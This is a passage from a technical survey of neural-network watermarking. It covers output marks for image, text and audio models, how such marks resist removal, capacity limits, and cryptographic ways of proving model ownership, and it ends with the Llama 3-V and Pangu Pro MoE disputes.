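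The step of 20 that Zhang and colleagues used gives about 2,070 colours, or 11 bits. They count a reading as correct if no channel is off by more than 10 levels, which is half a step. Eleven bits would be enough to number some 2,000 customers if every reading were correct. Halving the step would add only three bits and make neighbouring colours easier to confuse.

Eleven bits also limit the evidence that one picture can provide. A colour picked at random would fall within the tolerance in all three channels about once in 1,800 tries. The odds for several pictures from the same suspect can't simply be multiplied, because their errors may not be independent. The main protection against false matches is that the extractor normally returns white for unmarked pictures.

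The hidden logo has a far larger nominal capacity than the edge mark, but the tests show only that a verifier can detect whether the logo is present. The edge mark's eleven bits can be used to identify the customer.

### Shielding the extractor from its own users

An owner may want other people to be able to check pictures, for example by offering the extractor as an online service that accepts a picture and returns any mark it finds. But this also lets outsiders query the extractor. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that query access to the model and the extractor is enough to remove the marks, although the paper's own tests gave the remover more information than queries return.

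The problem is that, besides the logo the verifier needs, the extractor's output contains tiny deviations that show how strongly the picture is marked. The shields leave the logo intact but make the deviations misleading.

The simplest shield acts on the answer just before the service returns it. Let W be the true mark and Z the extractor's raw answer. If the correlation between them is above 0.96, the service replaces Z with

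Z* = −P·Z + (P + I)·W,

where I is the identity matrix and P is a diagonal matrix of small positive numbers. To see the effect, write the raw answer as the true mark plus a deviation, Z = W + d. Then

Z* = −P·W − P·d + P·W + W = W − P·d.

The user still receives the mark, but the deviation is reversed and, with entries of P between 10^−5 and 10^−4, at least 10,000 times smaller. The service draws new entries for each query, so nobody can work out a fixed correction. If the correlation is 0.96 or lower, the service returns the raw answer, and an unmarked picture still gives a blank. If every entry of P were zero, the service would always return the stored logo for a marked picture, which amounts to answering yes or no.

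Two other versions act earlier in the extractor. One makes a very small random change to the submitted picture, and the other to the values in one of the extractor's hidden layers. The service picks each change so that the extractor's verdict stays nearly the same but an outsider's inferences from the answer become unreliable. An and colleagues consider these versions more secure because, unlike the first, they do not follow a formula that somebody might invert.

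| Where the shield acts | Added time per picture | What the person installing it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor's answer | About 0.1 milliseconds | The extractor's answers and the true mark |
| Submitted picture | About 70 milliseconds | The means to compute how the answer depends on the picture |
| Hidden layer | 33 to 60 milliseconds | Permission to alter the extractor's internals |

The tests used Zhang's type of hiding network on two services, deraining and the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion. The remover had 6,000 pictures for each service. Without a shield, the extractor returned an almost blank image for pictures the remover had treated, and the treated pictures still looked good, with a PSNR of 37.95 dB for deraining and 29.61 dB for generated images. With any of the three shields, the mark was readable in every picture, whether it was text, a black-and-white pattern,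 a detailed picture or a solid colour.

An and colleagues summarise this as a defence success rate of 100% under all settings, but against a remover who knew that a shield was in place and tried to compensate for it, the simplest shield was reliable only with entries of P at 10^−5 or below. The other two versions were reliable without such an adjustment.

The shields protect only against removers who learn from the extractor's outputs. An and colleagues say that removal methods that bypass the extractor are outside their scope, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues damaged the older marks with such a method, which needed only the pictures. An owner can also stop removers from learning from the outputs by keeping the extractor private, as Wu and colleagues do, but then nobody else can check a picture without the owner's help.

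## Why box-free marks need outputs with room to spare

Nearly all the box-free marks described so far are in pictures that image-processing models return, but the usual explanation for why these outputs can carry a mark, their entropy, is not specific to pictures. Fei and colleagues expect generative models to work with "other kinds of documents" too. If entropy is what matters, text and sound should also be able to carry marks, and the outputs of some models that process images should not.

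### Size, entropy and tolerance

A ten-class label carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the same limit that applies to each black-box query. A box-free mark cannot use these bits, because only one label is correct for a given picture and changing it to carry the mark would cause an error.

A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, each between 0 and 255. An owner could store one message bit in the last binary digit of each value, for a total of 196,608 bits. About half the values would change, each by one level, and the PSNR would be about 51 dB, better than for any marked picture in the previous section. Compression would destroy such a message, so practical schemes use many pixels for each bit. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) tests image marks of up to 4,096 bits, and its 1,024-bit version uses a block of 8 × 8 pixels for each bit.

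The contrast between a label and a picture combines three properties that do not always go together:

- Dimension is the number of values in the output.
- Entropy is how unpredictable the output is to someone who knows the input. A language model that picks its words partly at random has plenty.
- Tolerance is how far the output can move before anyone minds.

*Distributional Information Embedding* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the payload limit for text modelled as a long series of independent random tokens. If marked text must follow exactly the same probabilities as unmarked text, the highest rate at which a verifier can reliably read a message equals the entropy per token. If the owner may distort the probabilities a little, the limit rises to the highest entropy that any permitted distortion can reach.

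A typical denoising network has no entropy in this sense, since it always turns the same noisy photograph into the same clean one. It has room for a mark only because small changes to its output are acceptable. The measure of distortion must therefore treat a brightness of 200 as close to 201. The Wasserstein distance, one of the measures that He and colleagues allow, can do this. The Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot, because it is infinite for any change to a fully predictable output. A classifier's output is just as predictable, but it lacks this room because no other label is almost as good as the correct one, such as "frog".

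More pixels do not by themselves make more room for a mark. *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026) reports tests on 1024 × 1024 images, most of them enlarged from smaller originals. The enlargement left smooth regions that contained many pixels but were unsuitable for a mark.

### Segmentation maps: many values, little tolerance

A segmentation model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as tumour or background. Its output is as large as a picture but behaves like a collection of class labels.

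A mask of 256 × 256 pixels with two classes has 65,536 binary values. Suppose users would accept errors in 0.1% of them, or 66 pixels. There are about 2^750 ways to choose 66 pixels, so by this count the mask could hold about 750 bits. But the calculation does not account for whether the errors are visible, and stray pixels stand out in a mask's large uniform regions.

*StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of image mark on binary masks from medical images, from simple changes in the last binary digit to trained hiding networks, and found the marks either visible or easy to remove. Two earlier designs for segmentation leave ordinary masks unmarked. *Intellectual property protection for deep semantic segmentation models* (Ruan, Song and Liu, 2023) combines a trigger set with an extra "passport" layer that guards against forged claims. In *Trigger-Based Fragile Model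 Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024), the model returns a watermark in place of the mask only when the input is a trigger. Both trigger checks require the verifier to query the model.

Wu's box-free mark for scene labelling still had room in the output because Wu and colleagues treated the task as picture generation, so their model returned a colour picture of the labels. The mark could use small variations in those colours. Converting each colour back to the nearest class would probably erase it.

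StealthMark puts its mark in the probability map, the model's estimate for each pixel before a threshold turns it into a yes or no. For trigger inputs, the model's confidence in the background or the foreground drops slightly, but no pixel crosses the threshold. A feature attribution, like the one Shao and colleagues use, then reveals a QR code. With one large segmentation model, the check succeeded more than 95% of the time, and mask quality fell by less than 1%.

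The same network therefore has room for a watermark in its probabilities but almost none in its final masks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their check fails if a service returns only masks. They consider access to probabilities realistic because clinicians often need to adjust the threshold and some medical services already return probability maps. The check is still black-box, since the verifier has to send the triggers.

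### Class probabilities: some tolerance, but the verifier needs the inputs

Ordinary classifiers also compute a probability for each class. If a service reports probabilities for ten classes to four decimal places, and users tolerate shifts of up to half a percentage point either way, each probability has about 100 usable values, or 6.6 bits. Only nine can be set independently, because all ten must add up to 1, so one answer could hold about 60 bits, or somewhat fewer when the model is nearly certain.

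Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, use this tolerance for a yes-or-no mark called CosWM. The owner picks a class, a frequency f and a random direction v. For each input x, the product p = v · x is a single number, and the owner makes the chosen class's probability rise and fall with cos(f · p). If q is the original probability and ε the strength of the mark, the service returns

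q̂ = (q + ε(1 + cos(f · p))) / (1 + 2ε).

The probabilities of the other classes shift in the opposite direction, so the total remains 1. With ε = 0.05, a probability of 0.90 ends up between 0.82 and 0.91. The owner also trains the model on these altered probabilities, which kept the accuracy loss within one percentage point.

A surrogate that imitates the probabilities learns the wave as well. To find it, the verifier takes four steps:

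1. Send the suspect model a sample of the pictures that its builder used as queries, which the owner's service can store.
2. Compute p for each picture and discard answers with a low probability for the chosen class.
3. Plot the remaining probabilities against p and measure how strongly they oscillate at each frequency.
4. Compare the strength at the secret frequency with the strength elsewhere.

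About 100 pictures were enough when the surrogate had imitated one model. With a different random direction, the same answers looked like noise.

The wave is also meant to survive when a thief averages the answers of several models before training the surrogate. Averaging over N models divides the wave's height by N but does not change its frequency. Charette and colleagues needed about 1,000 pictures when the thief used eight models. They compared CosWM with *DAWN* by ranking 110 surrogates, ten of which had learned from the marked model. The two methods picked out the ten about equally well when the thief used one or two models, and CosWM did clearly better with four or eight.

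CosWM marks every answer, as a box-free scheme does, and the verifier can use ordinary pictures. But the verifier must know which picture produced which answer, because it needs the picture to compute p, the value by which it sorts the probabilities. A log of inputs and their full probabilities would be enough, so the verifier does not strictly need to query the model.

In principle, an owner might build a mark that is readable from a classifier's probabilities alone, but it would have little use, because people share pictures and texts while hardly anyone publishes those probabilities.

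### Labels: altering a few answers

DAWN marks the labels themselves by returning a few wrong ones. A keyed hash of each input determines whether the service alters its response, so the choice looks random but the same input always gets the same answer. To alter a response, the service shuffles the most probable classes and returns a wrong label. This happens to fewer than 0.5% of queries, and the reported loss of accuracy is between 0.03% and 0.5%.

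The service does not try to tell honest customers from thieves, so both get the same share of wrong answers. A client who sends 50,000 queries at the 0.5% rate receives about 250 altered answers, and the owner keeps a record of them that also identifies the client. If the client trains a surrogate on all the answers, it usually learns the altered ones at least as well as the main task.

DAWN puts its mark in ordinary answers, but it is black-box because the verifier has to send the recorded inputs to the suspect model and count how many altered labels come back. An altered label looks like any other, and an observer who sees only a surrogate's ordinary labels cannot tell that the surrogate was trained on altered ones.

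Could a long run of labels carry a message without the inputs? If an owner may alter a share r of the answers from a model with C classes, the number of possible label sequences limits the message to

H(r) + r · log₂(C − 1)

bits per label, where H is the function from the capacity bound for bit strings. For r = 0.5% and ten classes, this is 0.061 bits. A 100-bit message would therefore need at least 1,600 labels, in their original order and from a single source. Counting alone does not rule this out, but real labels go to many customers and seldom circulate.

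| Scheme | Where the mark is | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN | Fewer than 0.5% of a service's labels | The recorded inputs and query access to the surrogate |
| CosWM | Every list of probabilities | About 100 or more inputs with the suspect's full probabilities |
| StealthMark | Probability maps for trigger pictures | The triggers, query access and full probability maps |

### Image generators: no single right answer

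A face generator should have more room for a mark than an image processor such as a denoiser, because any convincing face will do, whereas denoising has a correct result. Trigger inputs are also hard to use with many generators because, as Wu and colleagues note, a generator's only input may be a short list of random numbers.

Fei and colleagues marked both kinds of model with the same 100-bit method. They trained an encoder to hide bits in ordinary pictures and an extractor to read them. They then froze the extractor and trained the generator until the extractor could read the owner's bits from everything the generator made.

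One way to help the mark survive further training is to look for a wide flat minimum, a region of weight settings where the watermark loss is low throughout. Each training step makes four copies of the generator with small random changes to the weights, measures how well the extractor reads the mark from each copy's pictures, and adjusts the original to improve the average. Later changes to the weights are then more likely to leave the mark readable.

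The table shows results before anyone altered the models. The quality measure is the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) for the first four and the PSNR (higher is better) for the last two.

| Model's task | Bits read correctly | Quality without the mark | Quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from random numbers | 99.9% | 5.28 | 5.36 |
| Editing faces | 99.9% | 13.81 | 13.91 |
| Photographs into Monet-style paintings | 99.8% | 47.68 | 49.52 |
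| Scenes from a labelled layout | 96.8% | 46.80 | 50.59 |
| Removing noise | 99.9% | 39.70 dB | 39.24 dB |
| Fourfold enlargement | 100% | 25.92 dB | 23.61 dB |

The mark barely reduced the output quality of the two face models, but it raised the enlargement model's squared error by about 70%. The figures for paintings and scenes are rough because the test sets were small. After further training without the watermark loss, the extractor read more than 80% of the bits from the face generator's pictures, but only about 70% from the image processors'. The settings differed between models, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that image generators retain box-free marks better than image processors do.

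Even when 80 of 100 bits match, the capacity bound leaves at most 28 readable bits, although the p-value of the match is below 10^−9. Surrogates of the painting model, trained on its input-output pairs, kept between 72% and 79% of the bits. At 72%, the bound is about 15 readable bits out of 100.

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) brought similar marks to latent diffusion models, text-to-image generators that compose a picture in compressed form and then use a decoder network to turn it into pixels. The owner retrains only the decoder until a fixed extractor reads a 48-bit signature from every picture. This is quick enough to give each customer a copy with a different signature, and 48 bits allow about 280 trillion signatures. The verifier still recognised more than 90% of pictures cropped to 10% of their area, at a false-positive rate below one in a million.

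The signature is much less durable when someone has the decoder's weights. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu et al., 2024) reports that such a person could remove it from the model while keeping the pictures good. The pictures still have room for the mark, but the decoder can be changed so that it stops adding it.

Marks for finished pictures have since become longer. *SpecGuard* (2025) recovers 99% of a 128-bit message at a PSNR of 42.89 dB. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes other schemes whose payload depends on the size of the generator's compressed picture and how often each bit is repeated. The usual compressed form in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 values, so repeating each bit 64 times would leave 256 bits. But like Zhang and colleagues' hiding network, a mark that a service adds during or after generation does not protect stolen weights.

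### Text: length in place of pixels

Text can carry a mark in the choice among the many ways to say the same thing, and longer texts have more room for one. Because tokens are discrete, text can't hide a mark in slight changes, as an image can in its brightness.

The best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, works as follows:

1. Before each new token, a hash of the previous token and a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list.
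2. The model's probabilities for green tokens go up by a fixed factor, and the model picks a token as usual.
3. To check a text, the verifier recreates the lists with the key and counts the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green, unrelated text will contain about 50% green tokens, and marked text will contain more. The check is box-free because it requires only the text and the key. The binomial test applies with tokens in place of bits.

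Evidence of the watermark builds up faster when the model has many good choices for each token. Suppose the method multiplies the odds of green tokens by 7.4. If the model's probability is spread over many tokens, half of them green, then 88% of its choices will be green, and about 28 tokens will put the count four standard deviations above chance. If the model instead gives one token a probability of 99%, that token will nearly always appear, whatever its colour. Only 51.8% of the choices will then be green, and the verifier will need about 13,000 tokens for the same evidence.

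Better schemes narrow this gap but cannot close it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, showed that the minimum number of tokens needed grows in proportion to (1/h) · log(1/h), where h is the average entropy per token. For earlier methods it grew with 1/h². If h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best possible scheme needs 20 times as many tokens and the earlier ones need 100 times as many. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) also finds that texts with more entropy per token can be shorter for the same error rates.

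A message competes with the evidence for the same entropy. In the theory of He and colleagues, an owner who leaves the model's probabilities unchanged can use m different messages with a false-positive rate α only if

log₂ m + log₂(1/α) ≤ T · h,

where T is the number of tokens. The table applies this to a false-positive rate of one in a million.

| Entropy per token | Tokens for a yes or no | Tokens to identify one of 1,000 customers |
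|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 bits | 200 | 300 |
| 0.01 bits | 2,000 | 3,000 |

These are theoretical minimums for long texts, and He and colleagues say that current methods can carry only a few bits. The formula still shows why short, predictable answers cannot hold a mark. Thirty tokens at 0.1 bits each provide 3 bits, so even a yes-or-no check would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in eight. A model asked for the capital of France has almost no choice of words. Collecting a thousand copies of the same answer would not help, because the key divides the vocabulary the same way each time.

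Mathematics and programming fall between these extremes. *WaterMod* (2025) measures lower entropy per token in mathematical reasoning and code than in ordinary prose, and concludes that such text is harder to mark without lowering its quality. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) offers a guarantee for text that is predictable in most places, but counts only tokens with enough entropy. The guarantee is vacuous for a text with too few of these tokens, because the text meets its condition trivially.

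### When the language model itself carries the mark

In the green-list scheme, the program that picks the tokens adds the mark, and the model's weights stay the same. Someone who has the weights can therefore produce unmarked text by running the model with a different program.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2023) trains the mark into a model's weights. The model learns to imitate either the texts or the probabilities of another model that writes with a watermarking program. It then produces marked text with ordinary sampling. This worked for all three watermarking rules tested, so a verifier can check a language model's text even when someone else runs the model.

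The limits resemble those of image generators. The mark faded when Gu and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary text, and rules that distort the text less took many more examples to learn. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods against common modifications, such as further training, merging with another model and storing the weights at lower precision, and found none durable. *GaussMark* (Block and colleagues, 2025) avoids training by adding a small amount of secret random noise to the weights. The owner keeps a record of the noise and tests statistically whether a text depends on it.

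A surrogate can inherit a text mark too. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) detected the mark in models trained on text that was only 5% marked, with a p-value below 10^−5 under favourable conditions.

### Sound

Recorded sound is more like a picture than a text. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second contain 160,000 values, nearly as many as a 256 × 256 colour picture, and small changes to most of them are inaudible. *Smark* embeds a 100-bit mark in synthetic speech, the same length as Fei's mark in pictures.

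A mark can also pass from the training data into an audio generator. In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models*, San Roman and colleagues (2024) marked the recordings before training a model that generates audio in compressed form. The verifier recognised more than 75% of the model's outputs at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, even after the model was trained further. This shows only that the mark is present, since it carries no message to identify a customer.

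A speech recogniser also works with sound, but it returns a transcript, which must contain the words the speaker said. It therefore has hardly more freedom than a classifier.

### The version of the claim that holds

A box-free mark requires that users would accept many alternatives to the model's ordinary outputs, either because the model chooses among them at random or because small changes go unnoticed. The outputs that the verifier can collect must also contain enough of this freedom to hold both the message and the evidence that a mark is present. A text generator can therefore carry a box-free mark, while a segmentation model that returns plain masks has almost no room for one, even though it processes images.

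Whether a model meets this condition depends on its task. A language model meets it within a few hundred words when writing essays, but fails it when sorting emails into "spam" and "not spam", because it then has only two possible outputs, like a two-class classifier.

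## Proving ownership to a third party

An owner who finds a mark in a suspect model knows that the key is older than the copy, but a judge or a platform that hosts the model does not. Kallas and Furon (2022) argue in *ROSE* that the verifier should start by assuming that the claimant is a usurper. A real owner chooses a key and then marks the model, while a usurper takes a finished model and looks for a key that fits it. Both end up with a key and a high match count, so the verifier cannot tell them apart by the count alone.

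A low p-value is weaker evidence of ownership if the claimant could have tried many keys. If an unrelated key passes the test with probability p, a false claimant needs to try about 1/p random keys to find one that passes. At the 5% level that MPAI uses for one kind of weight watermark, that is about 20 keys.

### What the owner has to reveal

The judge's expert has to repeat the extraction, so the owner must hand over the secrets it depends on.

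| Access | What the expert needs from the owner | Risk once a thief knows it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Key matrix, marked layer and message, plus the secret inputs for activation marks | The thief can target the mark in other copies |
| Black-box | Triggers and their labels | The thief's service can refuse the triggers, or further training can change its answers |
| Box-free | Extractor and any key it takes | The thief can check whether an altered picture still carries the mark |

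In a white-box case, disclosing the key does little harm to the owner's claim, because the expert already has a fixed copy of the suspect's weights, but it endangers the owner's other copies of the model. Adi and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the key of a scheme like Uchida's can remove the mark, so the owner can use the key only once.

Black-box checks expose the owner's secrets more easily because the triggers go to the suspect's own server, where the suspect can record them even if the judge keeps them secret. The owner therefore needs a neutral witness to log the answers during the first check, since the triggers may no longer work in a second. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several trigger sets and using a new one for each check. Each extra set uses some of the model's capacity, which limits the number of checks.

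Revealing a box-free extractor does not weaken the evidence the owner has already collected, because a thief cannot change those pictures. The judge must still decide whether to trust the extractor, since the work on image-processing models showed that a badly trained one can find the owner's logo in any picture. The expert should therefore also run it on unmarked pictures from other sources, and with wrong keys if the scheme uses a key. If the owner keeps the extractor private and reports only the results, the judge has to take them on trust.

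### Forged marks that also match

An ambiguity attack is a false ownership claim based on a forged mark that also appears to verify. The forger may leave the model unchanged and fit a key to it. Forged marks made this way for Uchida's scheme matched on every bit. With a classifier, someone who has the model can slightly alter pictures so that it gives them any chosen label, and a set of such pictures looks like a trigger set. In a box-free scheme, a forger could presumably train a new extractor to return the forger's logo from the real owner's pictures.

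Alternatively, the forger adds a second mark to a stolen copy, and the dispute is then about which mark came first.

A claim therefore needs a date, a cryptographic link or both. A date shows that the key existed before the claimant could have seen the model. A cryptographic link, usually a hash function, keeps the claimant from freely choosing a key that fits the model.

### Fixing the triggers without showing them

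Adi and colleagues use a commitment scheme, which works like a locked box. The owner locks a value in the box and gives it away. Nobody else can open it, and the owner can't change what is inside. The owner of a marked model does the following:

1. Choose the triggers and their labels.
2. Commit to each trigger and each label separately, adding a fresh random string each time. A set of 100 triggers gives 200 commitments.
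3. Publish the commitments somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain.
4. In a dispute, give the judge the triggers, labels and random strings.

The judge first checks that the labels are wrong for their pictures, because any good classifier would return correct ones. The judge then checks that every commitment opens to the value shown and that the suspect model returns nearly all the labels.

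Adi and colleagues require the owner to publish the commitments before using them in a check. This rule is too weak, because a thief could steal the model, forge triggers to fit it and publish commitments to them before making a claim. The real owner must publish before anyone else has access to the model, so that the thief's date is always later, and an owner who forgets cannot fix this afterwards.

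Kallas and Furon criticise Adi and colleagues' scheme for ignoring forged pictures. Adi and colleagues say that random triggers make attacks based on backpropagation extremely hard, but they offer no experiment to support this. The objection is fair where dates are missing or disputed. Forged pictures don't help a forger who first saw the model after the owner's commitments were public, because the dates already show that the owner's claim came first.

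### Making a forged key expensive

ROSE adds protection that does not rely on dates. The owner picks a secret key and s ordinary training pictures to use as triggers. A hash function computes the triggers' labels from the key and all s pictures, and the owner trains the model to output those labels. The verifier recomputes the hash and compares the labels with the model's answers.

Kallas and Furon measure the evidence by its rarity R = −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a random key would match as well. They also estimate the forger's work. If the labels do not depend on the pictures, the forger can alter each picture until the model gives the required label. With 40 triggers, this takes about as much computation as running the model 8,000 times, which is very little.

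Hashing all the pictures together changes this, because altering one picture scrambles every label. The forger has to keep trying until enough labels happen to match, and the expected work is

W = s · (2t · ω_F + 2^R · ω_H),

where ω_F is the cost of running the model once, ω_H the cost of one hash and t the number of steps needed to forge one picture. The second term doubles with each additional bit of rarity.

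Hashing protects the owner only if the judge also requires enough matches. With 100 triggers and ten classes, 19 matches are significant at the 1% level. That threshold is adequate for an owner's private search but much too low for a court, because a forger would reach it after about 220 attempts. Reaching 30 matches would take about 40 million attempts, which is still feasible for a computer, and reaching 51 would take more than 10^24.

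ROSE's marks meet this stricter standard in most of the tests. With 40 triggers in a classifier of handwritten digits, 82.5% of the labels still matched after further training, which gives a rarity of 86 bits. Compressing the input images did more damage, lowering the match rate on CIFAR-10 by up to 32 percentage points, but with 128 triggers the rarity stayed above 130 bits. The marks lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

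White-box marks can use the same idea. NeuralMark makes the message a hash of the key matrix. Yao and colleagues note that the owner can also feed text such as a name or identifier into the hash. Someone who learns the key during a trial then cannot present it under another name.

### Triggers that can be shown a few at a time

In ChainMarks, the triggers depend on one another. The owner picks a secret seed K and a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The last trigger is B_L = F(K), and each earlier one is the hash of the next:

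B_(i−1) = F(B_i), for i from L down to 2.

The owner gets the trigger labels by writing the digital signature as a number whose base is the number of classes, then using each digit as the label for one trigger. A 256-bit signature would label 78 triggers for a ten-class model but only 39 for a 100-class model.

As in Li and Wang's scheme, the owner reveals the chain from the front and keeps the rest secret. Given B_20, a verifier can compute B_19 down to B_1 and confirm that all 20 belong to one chain. An owner with 100 triggers can therefore run five checks with 20 triggers each.

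The chain also guards against forged pictures. Choi and colleagues explain that a forger can adjust pictures to get the right labels or generate them as a chain, but not both, because the hash gives no direction in which to adjust them. The forger can then only guess, which Choi and colleagues call infeasible. That is true at strict thresholds but not at the lenient one they suggest.

Their example of a digital signature, a hash of the owner's name, is also a poor choice because anyone can compute such a hash, and a claimant could vary the wording of the name until the labels happened to fit. Creating a real signature requires a private key, and a court can compare the matching public key with a certificate issued before the dispute.

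Showing the triggers in stages can also fail, because they all look like random noise. Once a rival has seen the first 20, it could make its service reject every noisy input. The owner could then get no answers to the remaining 80, even though they are still secret.

### Passports

Fan and colleagues proposed a different defence in 2019. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which scale and shift the activations. In a network with digital passports, the scale and shift depend on secret inputs, such as pictures, that serve as the passport. The network works properly only with the right passport, so the owner can demonstrate ownership by supplying it. A forger would need a passport that passes the check without harming the network's accuracy. Later researchers moved the passport into a private branch that the owner trains alongside the normal network and uses only for verification. The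 check is white-box because the expert has to insert the passport into the network.

The scheme depends on false passports damaging the network, and later work cast doubt on this. Choi and colleagues write that a forger may be able to find an alternative passport by optimisation, and that altering the inputs can defeat the mark. Yao and colleagues describe a later passport scheme whose designers also judged that tying the passport to the network's performance was not enough, so they added a hash that links passports to watermarks. That scheme therefore relies on the same kind of cryptographic link as ROSE and ChainMarks.

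### Proving a match without showing the key

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner could use one to show that a secret key extracts the mark, while keeping the key secret for later cases.

Adi and colleagues sketched a version for triggers. The owner commits to a large set, for example 400 triggers, and a hash of the commitments selects about half of them to open in public. Anyone can then check that the opened triggers have wrong labels. If the owner had included 20 correctly labelled pictures, the chance that none would be opened is about one in a million. For the unopened half, the owner proves in zero knowledge that the suspect model returns the committed labels. They left an efficient version as an open problem.

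*ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a working system for the activation watermarks of DeepSigns. The proof covers the whole DeepSigns extraction and the comparison with the owner's message, and shows that the bit error rate is within a stated limit.

The suspect model and the error limit are public, while the inputs, matrix, message and layer stay secret. The owner produces the proof once, and anyone with the verification key can check it.

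In the best case, producing the proof took 11 seconds on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, and checking it took one millisecond. The proof is 128 bytes long. A trusted party has to run a setup step first and repeat it if the computation changes.

These times are for small image networks with the mark in the first hidden layer. Proving one multiplication of two 128 × 128 matrices, which involves about two million products of numbers, took 18.7 seconds. A language model with eight billion weights computes about eight billion products per token. At the speed of that matrix proof, proving the whole model's computation for one token would take about 20 hours, if the computer had enough memory. Proving a mark in an early layer would take much less time. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an overview co-written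 by two of ZKROWNN's designers, still calls the overhead a significant barrier to practical use.

ZKROWNN also does not stop false claims by itself. Because the message is secret, a dishonest claimant could choose any inputs and any matrix, extract whatever bits result and declare them to be the message. The proof would be valid because the extraction does produce those bits. Sheybani and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the claimant follows the protocol, but Kallas and Furon tell judges not to assume this. Extending the proof to show that the key and message match a dated commitment, as Adi and colleagues sketch, would address the problem.

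Finally, the system is white-box, because the proof refers to a suspect model that everyone can see. It suits a model on a public download site, but a company whose model is a trade secret would resist publishing the weights so that others could check the proof.

### What the MPAI standard tests

A judge also needs to know whether the watermarking method works at all, and a standard test can help with that. MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) specifies how to measure a mark's effect on the network, its robustness and how much computation it requires. It covers both watermarks and fingerprints. IEEE, an engineering association, adopted the standard as IEEE 3309-2026 and published it in June 2026.

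To measure robustness, a tester takes M unmarked networks and makes D marked copies of each, with a different message in each copy. This gives M × (D + 1) networks, counting the unmarked originals. The tester alters them all with changes such as adding noise, pruning, lowering precision, further training, overwriting the watermark and training a surrogate, then runs the detector and counts the errors.

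MPAI calculates the false-positive rate by dividing false positives by the total number of networks, although only the M unmarked networks can produce them. With nine messages, a detector that wrongly found a mark in every unmarked network would have a reported rate of only 10%. A court should divide by M instead.

In 2026, MPAI applied the method to three schemes:

| Scheme | Access | Added training time |
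|---|---|---|
| Secret values at secret positions in the weights | White-box | None |
| Uchida's penalty with a random key | White-box | About 17% |
| Adi's trigger set | Black-box | About 63% |

None of them is box-free. MPAI's earlier requirements included marks in a network's outputs, and IEEE describes the original watermarking standard as covering messages read from a model "or any of its inferences". The method therefore allows box-free marks, but MPAI has not yet published results for one.

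MPAI concludes that all three marks remain readable until the altered network's performance drops. The results cover ordinary alterations but include no surrogate test, although the method provides for one. The earlier requirements also listed reordering the neurons, but the 2025 list omits it. Reordering made the marks of all three white-box schemes tested by de Sousa Trias and colleagues unreadable.

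The standard also does not cover forged claims. MPAI lists creating ambiguity among an attacker's possible aims, but it excludes cryptographic tools from the standard and assumes that the results do not depend on particular secret keys. A good score is therefore evidence that a mark lasts. Showing that a claimant chose the key honestly requires the dates and hashes described above.

### Two disputes over published models

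In the best-known recent disputes, the accusers did not rely on a deliberate watermark. In May 2024, three student developers released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. Users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a team from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had published shortly before. Both models' code and weights were public, so the accusers had white-box access.

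They pointed to nearly identical code with some names changed, and to weights that looked like MiniCPM's with random noise added. They also had behavioural evidence, since both models could read characters on ancient bamboo slips and made similar mistakes. The MiniCPM team said it had trained this ability on scans it had never released. Two of the developers apologised, and the model was withdrawn.

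The bamboo slips worked like an accidental trigger set because they were unusual inputs that an unrelated model should not be able to answer correctly. The team had made no dated commitment to the scans, so outsiders had to take its word that they were private. MiniCPM's earlier public release showed which model came first, and the similar weights made the accusation hard to deny.

Evidence from weights alone was less clear in a July 2025 case. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, using the public weights of both models. The group measured how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied having built its model by further training another company's model.

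The 0.927 correlation came from a fingerprint, so nobody had fixed a key beforehand and the probability of a chance match could not be calculated. The correlation is strong evidence only if independently trained models of similar design score much lower, and that has to be measured on many such models. If Qwen's developers had embedded a random message in its weights and made a dated commitment to it, the false-positive rate of a test for that message would have been known in advance.
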